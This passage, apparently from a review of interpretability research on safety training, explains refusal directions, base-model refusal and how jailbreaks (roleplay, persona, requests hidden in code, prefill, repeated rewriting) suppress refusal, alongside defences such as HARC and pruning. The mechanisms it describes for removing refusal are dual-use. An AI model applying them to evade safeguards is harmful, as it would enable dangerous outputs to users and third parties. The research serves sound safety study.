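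The four rows cover every possible combination of signs, so they sort neurons into groups that need not be separate mechanisms. Copying the activations of all four groups reduced toxicity more than DPO did in GPT-2 and Mistral, and slightly less in Llama and Gemma. This is also weaker confirmation than it seems, because the researchers selected neurons that DPO had made less toxic and left out those it had made more toxic.

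A further experiment avoids this problem by using no information from the trained models. Yang and colleagues took the 55 per cent of neurons most closely aligned with the toxicity direction, positively or negatively, and changed each activation by 1 per cent to reduce toxicity. These small, widespread changes lowered toxicity at least as much as DPO did in all four models, though they slightly reduced the quality of the text.

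Lee's reversal is compatible with the small share that Yang and colleagues attribute to the toxic neurons. Multiplying a neuron's key vector by ten drives it far beyond its normal range, so the reversal shows that toxic neurons can override the training, but not that the training worked by reducing their activation. On either analysis, the model keeps the ability to write toxic text, and many small changes suppress it.

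A change spread over thousands of neurons involves far more neurons than a wrapper of 5 to 15, but it can still act along one direction if each neuron contributes a little to the same vector. Lee and colleagues found that DPO moved the states for different prompts in a consistent direction, and in the artificial language DPO's changes were concentrated in a few directions. The number of neurons involved is therefore a poor measure of how simple the effect is.

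### A single direction for refusal

Refusal is the best-known case of a simple effect in a large model. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed the difference between its average states on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, at every layer and at several token positions after the instruction. Each difference was a candidate direction, and they used separate prompts to choose the one that controlled refusal best.

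When Arditi and colleagues projected the chosen direction out of the residual stream throughout each model, the models largely stopped refusing harmful requests. When they added it, the models refused harmless ones. These tests establish that the direction can control refusal in these models, but not what it represents. The researchers call it the "refusal direction" because of its effect, and allow that it might represent something else, such as harm or danger.

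Later work distinguishes failing to recognise harm from failing to refuse. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, describes experiments in which Zhao and colleagues found one direction for harmfulness at the end of the user's instruction and another for refusal at the tokens that follow it. Changing each direction had a different effect, and a model could still represent a request as harmful after a jailbreak had stopped it from refusing. A missing refusal therefore doesn't prove that the model failed to recognise harm.

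Wollschläger and colleagues challenged the idea that there is only one refusal direction. *Minionese* reports that they searched for directions by optimisation, without averaging states, and found "concept cones", regions spanned by several basic directions in which any direction can control refusal. If r₁ and r₂ are basic directions of a cone, every mixture a·r₁ + b·r₂ with positive a and b is also in the cone. The difference between averages picks out one such mixture, and its success does not show that the others would fail.

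Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, compared refusals made for different reasons. They assembled eleven sets of prompts, including requests for help with crimes, hate speech, unqualified professional advice, questions too incomplete to answer and requests that treat the model as a person. They computed a direction for each set in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B. In Gemma, cosine similarities between the directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were close to perpendicular. The directions for safety refusals resembled one another more than they resembled those for missing information or missing abilities.

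These similarities are lower than the 0.70 to 0.79 that Son and colleagues found between refusals for lack of knowledge and refusals for safety. The choice of prompts could explain part of the gap. Son and colleagues matched their prompts closely. Joad and colleagues used the same pool of harmless prompts for most of their sets, so the directions they found also reflect differences in subject matter.

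Adding any of the directions nevertheless had much the same effect on refusal rates. On 200 prompts, chosen so that each model initially refused half of the harmful and half of the harmless ones, most directions raised both refusal rates to nearly 100 per cent. The directions differed mainly in how they changed the wording of refusals. One made the model stress that it was not human, while another made it cite the law or moral objections. However, refusal rates near 100 per cent leave little room for differences between directions. At lower strengths, the directions for missing information and missing abilities took effect somewhat more gradually, and the one for incomplete questions had almost no effect on refusal rates in Qwen even at the reported strength.

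The directions differed more clearly when they were removed. Joad and colleagues took harmful prompts that a model had refused, covering all eleven kinds, then removed one direction and counted how many refusals disappeared. Removing a direction computed from a single set eliminated at most 14 per cent of refusals in Gemma, 14 to 39 per cent in Llama and 1 to 74 per cent in Qwen. But removing a direction computed from a mixture of all eleven sets eliminated 81 per cent in Gemma, 70 per cent in Llama and 87 per cent in Qwen.

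The mixed direction is still a single direction, so this result supports part of the original claim. Most refusals depend on something the eleven kinds have in common, and a direction computed from one kind of prompt captures it badly. However, the figures for the direction closest to Arditi's are hard to interpret. Joad and colleagues report that safety refusals collapsed when they removed this direction, but doing so eliminated only 2 per cent of Gemma's refusals on the pooled prompts, even though over half of the prompt categories concerned safety or content policy.

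Joad and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find what the directions share. In each set, they picked out the features that were active more often on refused harmful prompts than on answered harmless ones. A small group of features recurred across the sets, and a larger number were specific to one or a few kinds of refusal, such as legal disclaimers. Steering with the top ten features for a set reproduced the general increase in refusals, while steering with random features had much weaker effects. This fits the sequence Son and colleagues proposed, in which a model first selects refusal and then the reason for it.

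Refusal also depends on directions that represent other things, such as persona. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* reports that steering a model towards a "compliant" persona suppresses refusal in the late layers. Refusal returned when the researchers removed the persona's contribution in those layers or added the refusal signal back there, but not when they added the signal earlier. This successful restoration test shows that the block occurs after the model first represents refusal.

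### Refusal in base models

Base models already refuse some harmful requests, which is evidence that post-training does not create refusal from nothing. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Base LLMs refuse too*, using conversation-style prompts. The base models refused 48 per cent of harmful requests and the chat models refused 90 per cent. Both refused 3 per cent of harmless requests.

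Base and chat models also appeared to use the same refusal mechanism in at least two cases. Kissane and colleagues computed the refusal direction from the chat versions of Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, then applied it to the base versions. Adding the direction made the base models refuse, and removing it made them comply. The researchers conclude that chat training reinforces a mechanism the base models already have.

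The newer base models were trained on web text that may contain conversations with ChatGPT and other assistants, so they could have learned to refuse by imitating the refusals of models that had already been through post-training. This complicates the conclusion, so Kissane and colleagues also examined LLaMA 1 7B, whose training data predates the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. In that model, the evidence instead pointed to a larger contribution from chat training.

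Refusal does not depend entirely on such conversations, though. In the discussion below *Base LLMs refuse too*, one of the researchers reports that Pythia 12B, an open base model trained on a public text collection called the Pile, refused 13 per cent of harmful requests, and all of them when the prompt began by describing a helpful and polite AI assistant. The figures show that a base model can predict refusal as something an assistant would plausibly say, but not that Pythia could reliably recognise harm. Many of its responses were "incompetent refusals", and without the description it often produced nonsense.

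For recent models, this evidence favours the view that post-training amplifies refusal rather than creating it. Post-training roughly doubled the refusal rate for harmful requests and, in the two models tested, worked through an existing direction. Both findings fit Lindsey and colleagues' proposal that, in Claude 3.5 Haiku, concepts of harm come from pretraining and post-training connects them to refusal. But a base model that refuses harmful requests half the time is still far from a safe assistant, and post-training could have created the connections that make refusal dependable even if the direction already existed.

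### How the training method shapes refusal

Most studies of refusal take a finished chat model as given, so they cannot show whether a different training method would have produced a different mechanism. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained three base models themselves: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B. They trained a version of each with three methods:

- supervised fine-tuning on example answers;
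- reasoning-augmented fine-tuning, in which the examples first set out why a request is safe or harmful;
- odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), which teaches the model to prefer a chosen answer over a rejected one.

The first figure in each cell below is the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded, using seven formats from the StrongREJECT test that range from direct questions to role play and encoded text. The second is the percentage of harmless but dangerous-looking requests that the models refused.

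| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 65.5 / 6.0 | 72.1 / 0.4 | 33.3 / 17.2 |
| Supervised | 34.3 / 59.6 | 31.0 / 36.0 | 7.4 / 62.4 |
| Reasoning-augmented | 6.7 / 42.8 | 7.9 / 0.8 | 4.3 / 24.0 |
| ORPO | 1.2 / 34.4 | 0.0 / 31.6 | 3.8 / 32.0 |

Of the three methods, supervised fine-tuning left the models most vulnerable to harmful requests and also made them refuse harmless requests most often. A general increase in the tendency to refuse could not explain this pattern, since a model that refused more would be safer. The other two methods taught the models to distinguish harmful from harmless requests better. In Gemma, reasoning examples reduced the attack success rate to 8 per cent with almost no needless refusals. Reasoning helped much less on a separate, larger set of jailbreak prompts, where attacks succeeded 37 to 45 per cent of the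 time, compared with 3 to 22 per cent after ORPO.

The internal differences partly follow the same pattern. Nguyen and colleagues computed a refusal direction for every version and found that each training method had moved it away from the base model's direction and from those of the other methods. For all three base models, the directions after supervised fine-tuning and ORPO were closer to each other than either was to the direction after reasoning-augmented training. In Llama and Qwen, the first two methods produced a signal that peaked in the later middle layers and then declined, while the signal after reasoning-augmented training rose gradually through the network.

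The researchers then used activation patching to find which components promote or oppose refusal. In Llama after supervised fine-tuning, the strongest effect came from an attention head in layer 30 that opposed refusal, with a score of −0.33. After reasoning-augmented training, this head's score was −0.20, and an MLP in layer 31 promoted refusal with a score of 0.90. After ORPO, the head's score was −0.15, and many MLPs contributed. In Gemma, supervised fine-tuning and ORPO spread the effect almost evenly over heads and MLPs, while reasoning-augmented training concentrated it in a few MLPs, some of which opposed refusal. In Qwen, MLPs dominated under every training method.

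The head that opposes refusal in Llama need not be a defect that training introduced. It has the same kind of effect after all three methods, which suggests that the base model already had it. Ahmad and colleagues found that healthy models also have components that push against the right answer. If so, the methods differ in how much they weaken or outweigh an existing component.

The study's design limits how much of this we can attribute to the training objective. ORPO needs pairs of answers, so Nguyen and colleagues used 11,179 prompts for it, while the other two methods used 20,000, of which 16,000 were harmless. Some of ORPO's advantage could come from this difference in data. The reasoning-trained models also start their answers differently. If a model's first words introduce an argument about whether the request is safe, its state just before answering will differ from that of a model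 about to apologise, even if both later use the same mechanism to refuse.

The measurements also vary. When Nguyen and colleagues ran the same ORPO version of Gemma twice under matched conditions, its responses to 18 of 256 harmless prompts changed from refusal to compliance. Rankings of the most important components were stable for reasoning-augmented Gemma but not for the other two versions, where the components had such similar effects that small changes could reorder them.

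The effect of training also depends on both method and model when models should refuse because an image does not contain the answer. In one test condition in *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026), supervised fine-tuning and ORPO raised refusal to between 84 and 95 per cent in all three models. DPO raised it to 89 per cent in one model but left it at 31 and 40 per cent in the other two. Even when refusal rates were close to the maximum, models sometimes declined to answer and then gave an answer in the same response.

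### How much of the wrapper picture holds

The wrapper picture claims that the original ability survives fine-tuning and that fine-tuning adds something small and local on top of it. The evidence for the first claim is stronger. Counting returned when researchers pruned a few neurons, toxic language returned when they amplified seven, and chat models answer harmful requests once researchers remove the refusal direction. Nguyen and colleagues did not test survival, since they studied how models refuse, not the abilities that refusal suppresses.

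The claim about location has less support. All nine of Nguyen and colleagues' trained models had their strongest effects on refusal in late layers, where a wrapper should be. But depending on the method and the base model, these effects were sometimes concentrated in one MLP and sometimes spread over nearly every component measured. DPO's effect on toxicity involved about half of all neurons. Whether an engineer can find a small removable part may therefore depend on how the model was trained.

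Lee and colleagues suggested that the difference arises because DPO penalises a model for moving far from its original behaviour, which might favour many tiny changes over a few large ones. Ordinary fine-tuning has no such penalty. The results for ORPO count against this as a full explanation, because ORPO also lacks the penalty yet produced spread-out mechanisms in Llama and Gemma. Supervised fine-tuning, which has no penalty either, produced a concentrated mechanism in Llama and an evenly spread one in Gemma. The starting model seems to matter at least as much as the objective, perhaps because training builds on the model's existing mechanisms for recognising harm and refusing.

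## What happens inside a model during a jailbreak

A jailbreak is a prompt, or some other manipulation of a conversation, that gets a model to answer a harmful request it would normally refuse. Since safety training leaves the model's ability to write harmful text mostly intact, a jailbreak only has to prevent the refusal. The model may fail to represent the request as harmful, or it may represent the harm without forming a refusal. It may also begin to form a refusal but be pushed more strongly towards other text.

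The suppression account fits a jailbreak if the computation behind a refusal still runs but something reduces its effect. Developers do not train assistants to comply with jailbreaks, so a dedicated mechanism for complying is unlikely. It is more plausible that jailbreaks reuse ordinary abilities, such as playing a role and continuing a text, that can work against refusal. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers have to measure whether a model recognizes harm separately from whether it refuses.

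### Recognising harm and refusing

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, examined a model's internal states at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt. The second position comes slightly later because the conversation format adds a few fixed tokens after every instruction. The model has processed the entire request by both points.

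The model usually refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones, so the researchers used its mistakes to separate harm from refusal. They located one cluster of internal states for harmful instructions that the model refused and another for harmless instructions that it answered. At the end of the instruction, the states for harmful requests that the model had wrongly answered were closer to the harmful cluster, and the states for harmless requests that it had wrongly refused were closer to the harmless one. At the end of the prompt, the states grouped by whether the model went on to refuse or answer, regardless of whether the request was harmful.

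These positions yield the harmfulness and refusal directions mentioned earlier, which have a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 in Llama 2. Yet adding either direction to a harmless instruction makes the model refuse, so refusal rates alone don't distinguish them. Zhao and colleagues added a question to each instruction, asking whether it could cause harm. The model had to reply "Certainly" if it could and "No" if it could not, so recognising harm required an affirmative answer. Adding the harmfulness direction to a harmless instruction changed the reply from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it as "No".

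The harmfulness direction seems to change how the model assesses the request, because a direction that merely promoted words of refusal could not produce "Certainly". The result for the refusal direction is ambiguous, because a direction that promotes negative words would produce "No" however the model assessed the request. Zhao and colleagues show in their conference slides that adding the refusal direction to a *harmful* instruction also gives "No", which suggests that it acts largely on wording. In reply to a reader's question about this, they say that the name "refusal direction" mainly describes the direction's effect, and they leave open whether models represent declining to answer as a concept.

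The refusal signal was low overall on jailbreak prompts, but the harm signal stayed high for some kinds. Zhao and colleagues built a classifier from the harm signal in Qwen2 that identified 75 per cent of jailbreaks that use persuasion. Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe text, identified 17.8 per cent.

Part of the harm signal seems to predate post-training. *harmfulness directions in olmo* reports that directions from late-pretraining checkpoints of OLMo, an open model, modestly affected the finished assistant in the expected way. Directions from any stage of post-training had a much larger effect. This fits the earlier evidence that post-training strengthens concepts of harm that a base model already has.

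### A signal that fades before the answer begins

Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, studied prompts that place a harmful request inside a fictional role and situation. They tested the assistants Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 14B. Depending on the model and the set of requests, the assistants refused between 41.0 and 99.4 per cent of the harmful requests when asked plainly, but at most 10.4 per cent on average under roleplay.

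For every harmful request, the researchers wrote a benign one on the same topic, with the same grammatical form and the same kind of output. Subtracting the average state for the benign requests from the average for the harmful ones leaves a difference that mostly reflects harm. Let r be this difference without roleplay and δ the difference with it. The score

ρ = (δ·r) / (r·r)

gives the share of the original difference that survives along its original direction. If r is (4, 0), a δ of (3, 1) scores 0.75 and a δ of (0.4, 1) scores 0.1. Chowdhury and colleagues computed the score over the tokens of the request and again over the fixed tokens that introduce the model's answer.

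Three of the models had enough examples of both outcomes to compare. On AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, these were the scores in the last quarter of the layers:

| Where the researchers measured | Roleplay removed the refusal | The model still refused |
|---|---|---|
| At the request | 0.75–0.80 | – |
| Where the answer begins | 0.09–0.14 | 0.26–0.30 |

When a roleplay jailbreak succeeded, most of the difference was still present at the request, but little of it remained where the answer begins. Chowdhury and colleagues call this safety-relay attenuation. However, the signal also lost about 70 per cent of its strength when the model still refused, so the difference in signal between successful and failed jailbreaks is much smaller than the overall drop suggests.

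The score fell both because the difference shrank and because it changed direction. In Gemma, the difference at the start of the answer shrank to a quarter of its original length. That alone would have lowered the score to about 0.25, but it was 0.11. The Gemma results also help address a flaw in the design. For the Llama and Qwen models, the plain prompts included a general instruction to be helpful and the roleplay prompts did not, so two things changed at once. Gemma received no such instruction in either case and showed the same pattern.

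To test whether the faded signal matters, the researchers added r − δ to the states where the answer begins. At a strength of 1, this restores the average difference between harmful and benign requests from δ to r, its value without roleplay. In the best settings, the models then refused every request that roleplay had got them to answer. Removing the r component from plain harmful requests eliminated up to 96.8 per cent of refusals. These figures are the best from a search over many layers and strengths, some well above 1, and the researchers measured them on the same requests they had used to compute the directions.

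A later test used separate requests to build and evaluate the edit, although most of the evaluation requests had appeared earlier in the project. In this test, the edit moved the states towards their average in prompts without the fictional situation. Harmful answers fell by 54.5 percentage points in Llama, 71.7 in Gemma, 36.5 in Qwen2.5 and 13.2 in Qwen3. But refusals of benign requests rose by 33.5 points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma. An edit that makes a model refuse in general would stop a jailbreak whether or not the jailbreak had suppressed anything. The experiment shows that refusal depends on the states just before the answer, and gives weaker evidence that roleplay works by lowering a particular signal in those states.

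Chowdhury and colleagues also looked for the parts of Llama involved in the jailbreak. Replacing the output of three attention heads in layer 15 with their output from a prompt without the fictional situation cut harmful answers by 56.2 points, and replacing random groups of heads did not reproduce this. Putting the heads' roleplay output into a prompt without the situation raised harmful answers by only 20.5 points. They also tested what the heads respond to, but the results changed with the wording of the test prompts. In the same model, Kumarappan and Mujoo found that a wrong answer from peers takes effect between layers 14 and 18. Both failures may therefore involve middle-layer heads that bring in information from the surrounding text, though nobody has checked whether they are the same heads.

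### Attacks that lower different signals

Roleplay leaves the harm signal at the request mostly intact, but not every attack does. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared three attacks on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B by measuring the harm and refusal signals before the answer began. An attack that gives the model a persona left the harm signal active and lowered the refusal signal, much as in the roleplay study. An attack that hides the request in computer code lowered both signals, making them almost the same as for harmless prompts.

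The third attack rewrites the request repeatedly until the model complies. It pushed the harm signal below its level for harmless prompts but left the refusal signal active. Chua and colleagues conclude that successful jailbreaks suppress at least one of the two signals. The result also shows that an active refusal signal at the end of the prompt does not guarantee a refusal. Either refusal requires both signals, or the refusal direction captures only part of what produces a refusal. The measurements come from layer 27 of Llama's 32, where the directions for the two signals are nearly perpendicular. The same attacks would be harder to tell apart at layer 12, where the directions largely coincide.

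Chua and colleagues then measured the signals during the first 32 tokens of the answer. Under the persona and rewriting attacks, both signals were strong again, similar to those in harmful answers the researchers had produced by removing the refusal direction. Under the code attack, they returned more weakly. The researchers infer that the model recognises harmful content while writing it, but too late to change its response. But they derived their harm direction for answers by comparing harmful text with benign text, so it may partly reflect the subject matter of the words already written. They also measured each attack at the token where its signal peaked, which makes the return look stronger than an average across tokens would.

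If detection and refusal come apart, training might tie them together. Chua and colleagues tried this with a method they call Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling, or HARC. For a harmful prompt, the training penalty is

max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref)

where p_harm and p_ref measure how far the internal states point along the two directions, and m is a target level. If m is 0.5, p_harm is 0.6 and p_ref is 0.1, the penalty is 0.4, all of it for the weak refusal signal. For a harmless prompt, the penalty rises with any activity along either direction. A similar penalty applies to states during the answer. The method also trains the model on written refusals and keeps its answers to harmless prompts close to the original ones.

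The formula contains no term that makes one signal depend on the other. It raises both on the same prompts, and after training the two directions did point more nearly the same way in the trained layers. These are the percentages of attacks that succeeded before and after training:

| Attack | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated rewriting | 47.0 → 6.0 | 74.8 → 14.0 |
| Persuasion | 65.5 → 1.0 | 72.8 → 4.0 |
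| Nested fiction | 24.5 → 1.0 | 63.7 → 1.0 |
| Request hidden in code | 35.0 → 29.0 | 41.7 → 34.0 |
| Average | 43.0 → 9.2 | 63.2 → 13.3 |

Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data lowered the averages less, to 15.7 and 25.7 per cent. It also made the models refuse 24 and 34 per cent of harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts, compared with 3.5 and 2.6 per cent after HARC. Some of that advantage may come from HARC's term for preserving harmless answers, which ordinary fine-tuning lacked.

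HARC barely weakened the code attack, and the trained models still represented its prompts as harmless. Chua and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a signal to strengthen, since HARC builds on what the model already represents as harmful. They did not test attacks designed to defeat HARC. Retraining the model on about 160 harmful examples can undo the method, which is consistent with the shallow changes that Jain and colleagues found after other kinds of fine-tuning.

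### When the answer has already begun

In a prefill attack, the attacker starts the model's answer with a few words of agreement, and the model continues from there. Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, studied this attack mainly in four small assistants with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. In the smallest, Qwen2.5 1.5B, the attack reduced refusals of harmful requests from 100 to 3 per cent.

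The attack cannot weaken the harm signal at the request, because the added words come after it. Each token's state depends only on that token and earlier ones, so the states at the request are identical with and without the added words. Kwon found that the signal was strong to begin with. On a scale from 0 to 1, a probe for harm averaged 0.975 on the requests that the model answered under attack and 0.055 on benign ones.

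Kwon then added the harm direction to different parts of the answer. Adding it to the first half, which included the supplied words and about seven more tokens, restored refusal on 42 per cent of requests. Adding it to the whole answer restored refusal on 41 per cent, and adding it to the second half did so on only 6 per cent, even at double strength. Replacing the entire state at the start of the answer with one from a harmful request restored refusal every time. A state from a benign request, used as a control, did the same, because the replacement itself disrupted the text already under way.

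A more specific edit worked better. Kwon calculated the average difference between the early states of refusals and those of attacked answers, then added it on new requests. The refusal rate rose from about zero to 74 per cent, while a random vector of the same length had no effect. For benign requests under the same attack, the rate rose only from 12 to 18 per cent.

These results are what one would expect if the supplied words suppressed a refusal. To find out how the words act, Kwon blocked attention to them from the early part of the answer. Refusals rose from 3 to 24 per cent and harmful content fell from 51 to 18 per cent. Blocking the same amount of attention to other parts of the prompt had almost no effect. Kwon then repeated the experiment in the base model:

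| Model | Harmful content under attack | Attention to supplied words blocked | Equal attention elsewhere blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, assistant | 51% | 18% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, base | 64% | 25% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base | 68% | 30% | 66% |

The supplied words keep the base model on the harmful text as strongly as they do the assistant, so their influence does not depend on a mechanism that suppresses safety training. Kwon concludes that the attack works mainly through the ordinary tendency to continue a text consistently. Kwon's assumption that the base model has no refusal to restore needs qualifying, because Kissane and colleagues found that several recent base models refuse many harmful requests. The probabilities still support Kwon's conclusion. When blocking attention lowered the probability of compliance, the share of the lost probability that went to refusal words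 was 0.24 in the assistant and only 0.03 in the base model.

The assistant therefore has a slight tendency to refuse that the base model mostly lacks. The experiment does not show whether this tendency was active but outweighed during the attack, or appeared only once the continuation had broken down. Blocking attention left most of the compliance intact, so the supplied words must also act through other routes. In the 7B assistant, blocking attention reduced harmful content but did not clearly restore refusals.

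Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, looked for the components on each side of this competition, using a related attack on Llama 2 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. To find the attention heads with the largest influence, they copied each head's output between a run where the model refused and one where the attack succeeded. They switched these heads off one at a time. They called a head a safety head if the attack succeeded more often without it, and a continuation head if the attack succeeded less often.

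The attack on Llama 2 normally succeeded on 16.0 per cent of AdvBench requests. As expected, multiplying the output of three safety heads by five reduced this to 4.4 per cent, while doing the same to three continuation heads raised it to 64.2 per cent. On another set of requests, a procedure that strengthened the safety heads' influence and subtracted the continuation heads' influence cut the attack's success rate from 58 to 10 per cent in Llama and from 68 to 7 per cent in Qwen. Applying the procedure to random heads instead reduced the rate only to 53 per cent in Llama and 67 per cent in Qwen.

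The labels describe how removing a head affects the attack, so they do not establish what the head computes. Deng and colleagues used the test with "Certainly" and "No" to examine the safety heads further. In Llama 2, switching them off reduced the share of harmful requests that the model identified as harmful from 89.0 to 51.5 per cent. In Qwen, switching them off made no difference, but amplifying them fivefold reduced the share from 97.1 to 44.6 per cent, presumably because they promoted "No" as a refusal. Llama's safety heads seem to help recognise harm, while Qwen's carry out the refusal.

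Deng and colleagues attribute the continuation heads to pretraining, but they did not test base models or examine what the heads do in harmless text. Kwon's base-model experiment provides some of the missing evidence, though for a different attack and mostly smaller models. If the heads do come from pretraining, these jailbreaks reuse existing machinery for continuing text, which outweighs refusal.

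### Heads that stay active under attack

The harm signal survives some attacks that change the prompt, and competition does not explain why. Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, compared attention heads in Llama 3 8B and Llama 2 7B on harmless requests, plain harmful requests and successful attacks. They took the refusal direction from a middle layer and worked backwards through the heads' weights to calculate how much each earlier head could contribute to it.

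Many heads that distinguished harmful from harmless requests behaved much the same during a jailbreak. Among those that changed in Llama 3, 21 contributed less to refusal and 17 contributed more. In Llama 2, 20 contributed less and 19 contributed more. The weakened heads were mostly in the first four layers, and the strengthened ones were mostly in layers 5 to 12.

Yin and colleagues then imitated the weakening on plain harmful requests, which the models normally refused. Pushing the output of eight weakened heads away from refusal made Llama 3 answer 95.0 per cent of these requests and Llama 2 answer 81.6 per cent. When they intervened on about 20 random heads instead, the models answered 4.0 and 10.2 per cent, respectively. Losing the contribution of a few early heads is therefore enough to prevent refusal, though Yin and colleagues point out that not every real attack need work this way.

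The evidence about the strengthened heads is more mixed. Switching them off during an attack reduced the average activity of middle-layer heads by 18 per cent in Llama 2 and 14 per cent in Llama 3, so they sustain some of the surviving signal. But the attacks had already weakened that signal, reducing the same activity by 44 and 28 per cent respectively compared with plain harmful requests.

It is also unclear whether the strengthened heads detect harm in the request. Yin and colleagues divided each head's activity into a part due to the original request and a part due to the text the attack added. The request contributed about equally to the weakened and strengthened heads. The added text lowered activity in the weakened heads by about 1.5 standard deviations and raised it in the strengthened heads by about the same amount. The strengthened heads may therefore respond to something unusual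 about the attack.

A detector that reads a broader set of components and needs no training provides better evidence that information about harm survives. In Gemma 2B, judging requests by whether the model refused them scored 0.470 across ten datasets, where a score of 1 means no missed harmful requests and no false alarms. Reading the internal activity raised the score to 0.853. In Llama 3 8B, the detector scored 0.888, slightly above the 0.880 scored by WildGuard, a model trained for this task.

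### Explaining a single jailbreak

Two jailbreaks of the same type can work differently, and averaging over many attacks can hide this. *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2026) searches for a small set of internal changes that would have made one jailbreak fail. It compares the successful jailbreak with the plain request that the model refused, and uses sparse autoencoder features as the candidate changes.

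Let D measure how much the probabilities for the first word of the answer differ between the two prompts. For each token and each feature direction v, the method estimates how D would change if the jailbreak's state h_j took the value of the plain request's state h_o along v:

change in D ≈ (∂D/∂h_j · v) × ((h_o − h_j) · v)

If D rises by 0.5 for each unit along v, and the plain request's state lies 2 units lower along v, the estimated change in D is −1. The method makes the change with the largest estimated reduction in D. It then recalculates all the estimates, because one change can alter the effect of the next, and repeats.

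In Llama 3.1 8B, six to eight changes in an early layer were enough on average to restore the first word of the refusal. Gemma 3 27B needed about nine, and they worked only from layer 36 onwards. Two earlier methods usually still failed after 20 changes. Kumar and Ahuja counted a refusal as restored when the first word matched, a test that is sometimes wrong about the full answer.

In one jailbreak of Llama, two changes in layer 11 were enough to restore refusal. One strengthened a feature that responds to harmful requests, and the other weakened a feature that responds to harmless requests about programming. The attack had apparently weakened the first feature and strengthened the second, which made the request look innocent. In layer 3, restoring refusal took five changes, most of which weakened features for harmless or generic text. The last change strengthened a feature for harmless questions,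 and the researchers could not explain why this helped. A search over every token and thousands of features can also find a combination of changes that restores refusal without reversing what the attack did.

### Which explanation fits which jailbreak

Roleplay and persona attacks are the best examples of a model detecting harm but failing to refuse. The harm signal remains strong at the request, but the refusal signal is weak when the answer begins. This is suppression in the strict sense only if the model forms a refusal signal and then loses it. Chowdhury and colleagues' scores compare two positions in the prompt, so they cannot show whether a stronger refusal signal ever existed under roleplay. The earlier experiment that steered a model towards a compliant persona points to suppression, but it did not use a roleplay prompt.

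The attacks that Yin and colleagues collected fit suppression better than added circuitry. Attention heads that support refusal on a plain request contribute less when the attack's text surrounds the same request, and artificially weakening a few of these heads reproduces the failure. The sample combines several kinds of attack, and only 2 to 3 per cent of the attempts met the inclusion criteria, so the result may not hold for each kind.

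Requests hidden in code fit neither description. Before the answer begins, the model shows little sign of having detected harm, so it has no complete judgement to reconnect to refusal. HARC's small effect on this attack supports this interpretation. Repeatedly rewriting a request also lowers the harm signal, but some of the drop may be warranted, since the rewritten request can also look less harmful to a human reader.

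Prefill attacks are consistent with an ordinary ability competing with refusal, because a base model depends on the supplied words in the same way. The same explanation probably applies to the attack that Deng and colleagues studied. Competition and suppression can occur together, since a refusal that forms and then loses to a stronger continuation no longer affects the output. None of these experiments identifies the weights that produce the harmful text once refusal has failed.

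## Whether harmful answers have weights of their own

Once a jailbreak has overcome a model's refusal, the model could write the harmful answer with the weights it uses for all its other text, or with weights used mainly for harmful answers. The strongest evidence for specialised weights comes from Orgad and colleagues, who applied their pruning method, B-TAP, to Llama 3.1 8B and to the 14B and 32B versions of Qwen2.5. They set about 0.0005 per cent of the parameters to zero, or about 40,000 weights in a model with 8 billion. The pruned models' answers were much less harmful, though the size of the drop depended on the attack.

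### Harm scores before and after pruning

The researchers used 412 harmful requests from AdvBench to choose which weights to prune. They tested the pruned models mostly on a different set of requests, for adult content, hate speech, malware, physical harm and private information. An automated grader, StrongREJECT, scored each answer from 0 to 1. An answer scores high only if the model complies and gives specific, relevant information.

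In a prefill attack, pruning lowered the average score from 0.55 to 0.04 in Llama and from 0.17 to 0.00 in Qwen 14B. These are the scores before and after pruning under other attacks, with a dash where the attack did not work on the unpruned model:

| Attack | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 14B | Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request encoded in Base64 | – | 0.139 → 0.016 | 0.112 → 0.027 |
| Optimised string added to the request | 0.281 → 0.002 | – | – |
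| Jailbreak prompt with translated request | 0.238 → 0.001 | 0.150 → 0.001 | 0.337 → 0.002 |
| 256 examples of harmful answers in the prompt | 0.425 → 0.239 | 0.286 → 0.021 | 0.240 → 0.013 |
| Fine-tuning on harmless data | 0.300 → 0.036 | 0.204 → 0.083 | 0.224 → 0.153 |

Pruning helped Llama least when the prompt contained many harmful examples. With 16 examples, the pruned model scored 0.245, slightly higher than the original model's 0.218.

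All these attacks leave the model able to refuse, so pruning might have worked by strengthening refusal. Llama refused 85 per cent of plain harmful requests before pruning and 99 per cent after it. Orgad and colleagues therefore ran a harder test, in which they disabled refusal and supplied the beginning of the answer. Pruning lowered Llama's harm score in this test from 0.67 to 0.35, or by about half. The pruned Qwen 14B scored 0.13 and the pruned Qwen 32B scored 0.46. Their unpruned versions scored 0.67 and 0.66 on the same requests, with refusal disabled but no supplied beginning. Pruning thus removed most of the harm in Qwen 14B and less than a third in Qwen 32B.

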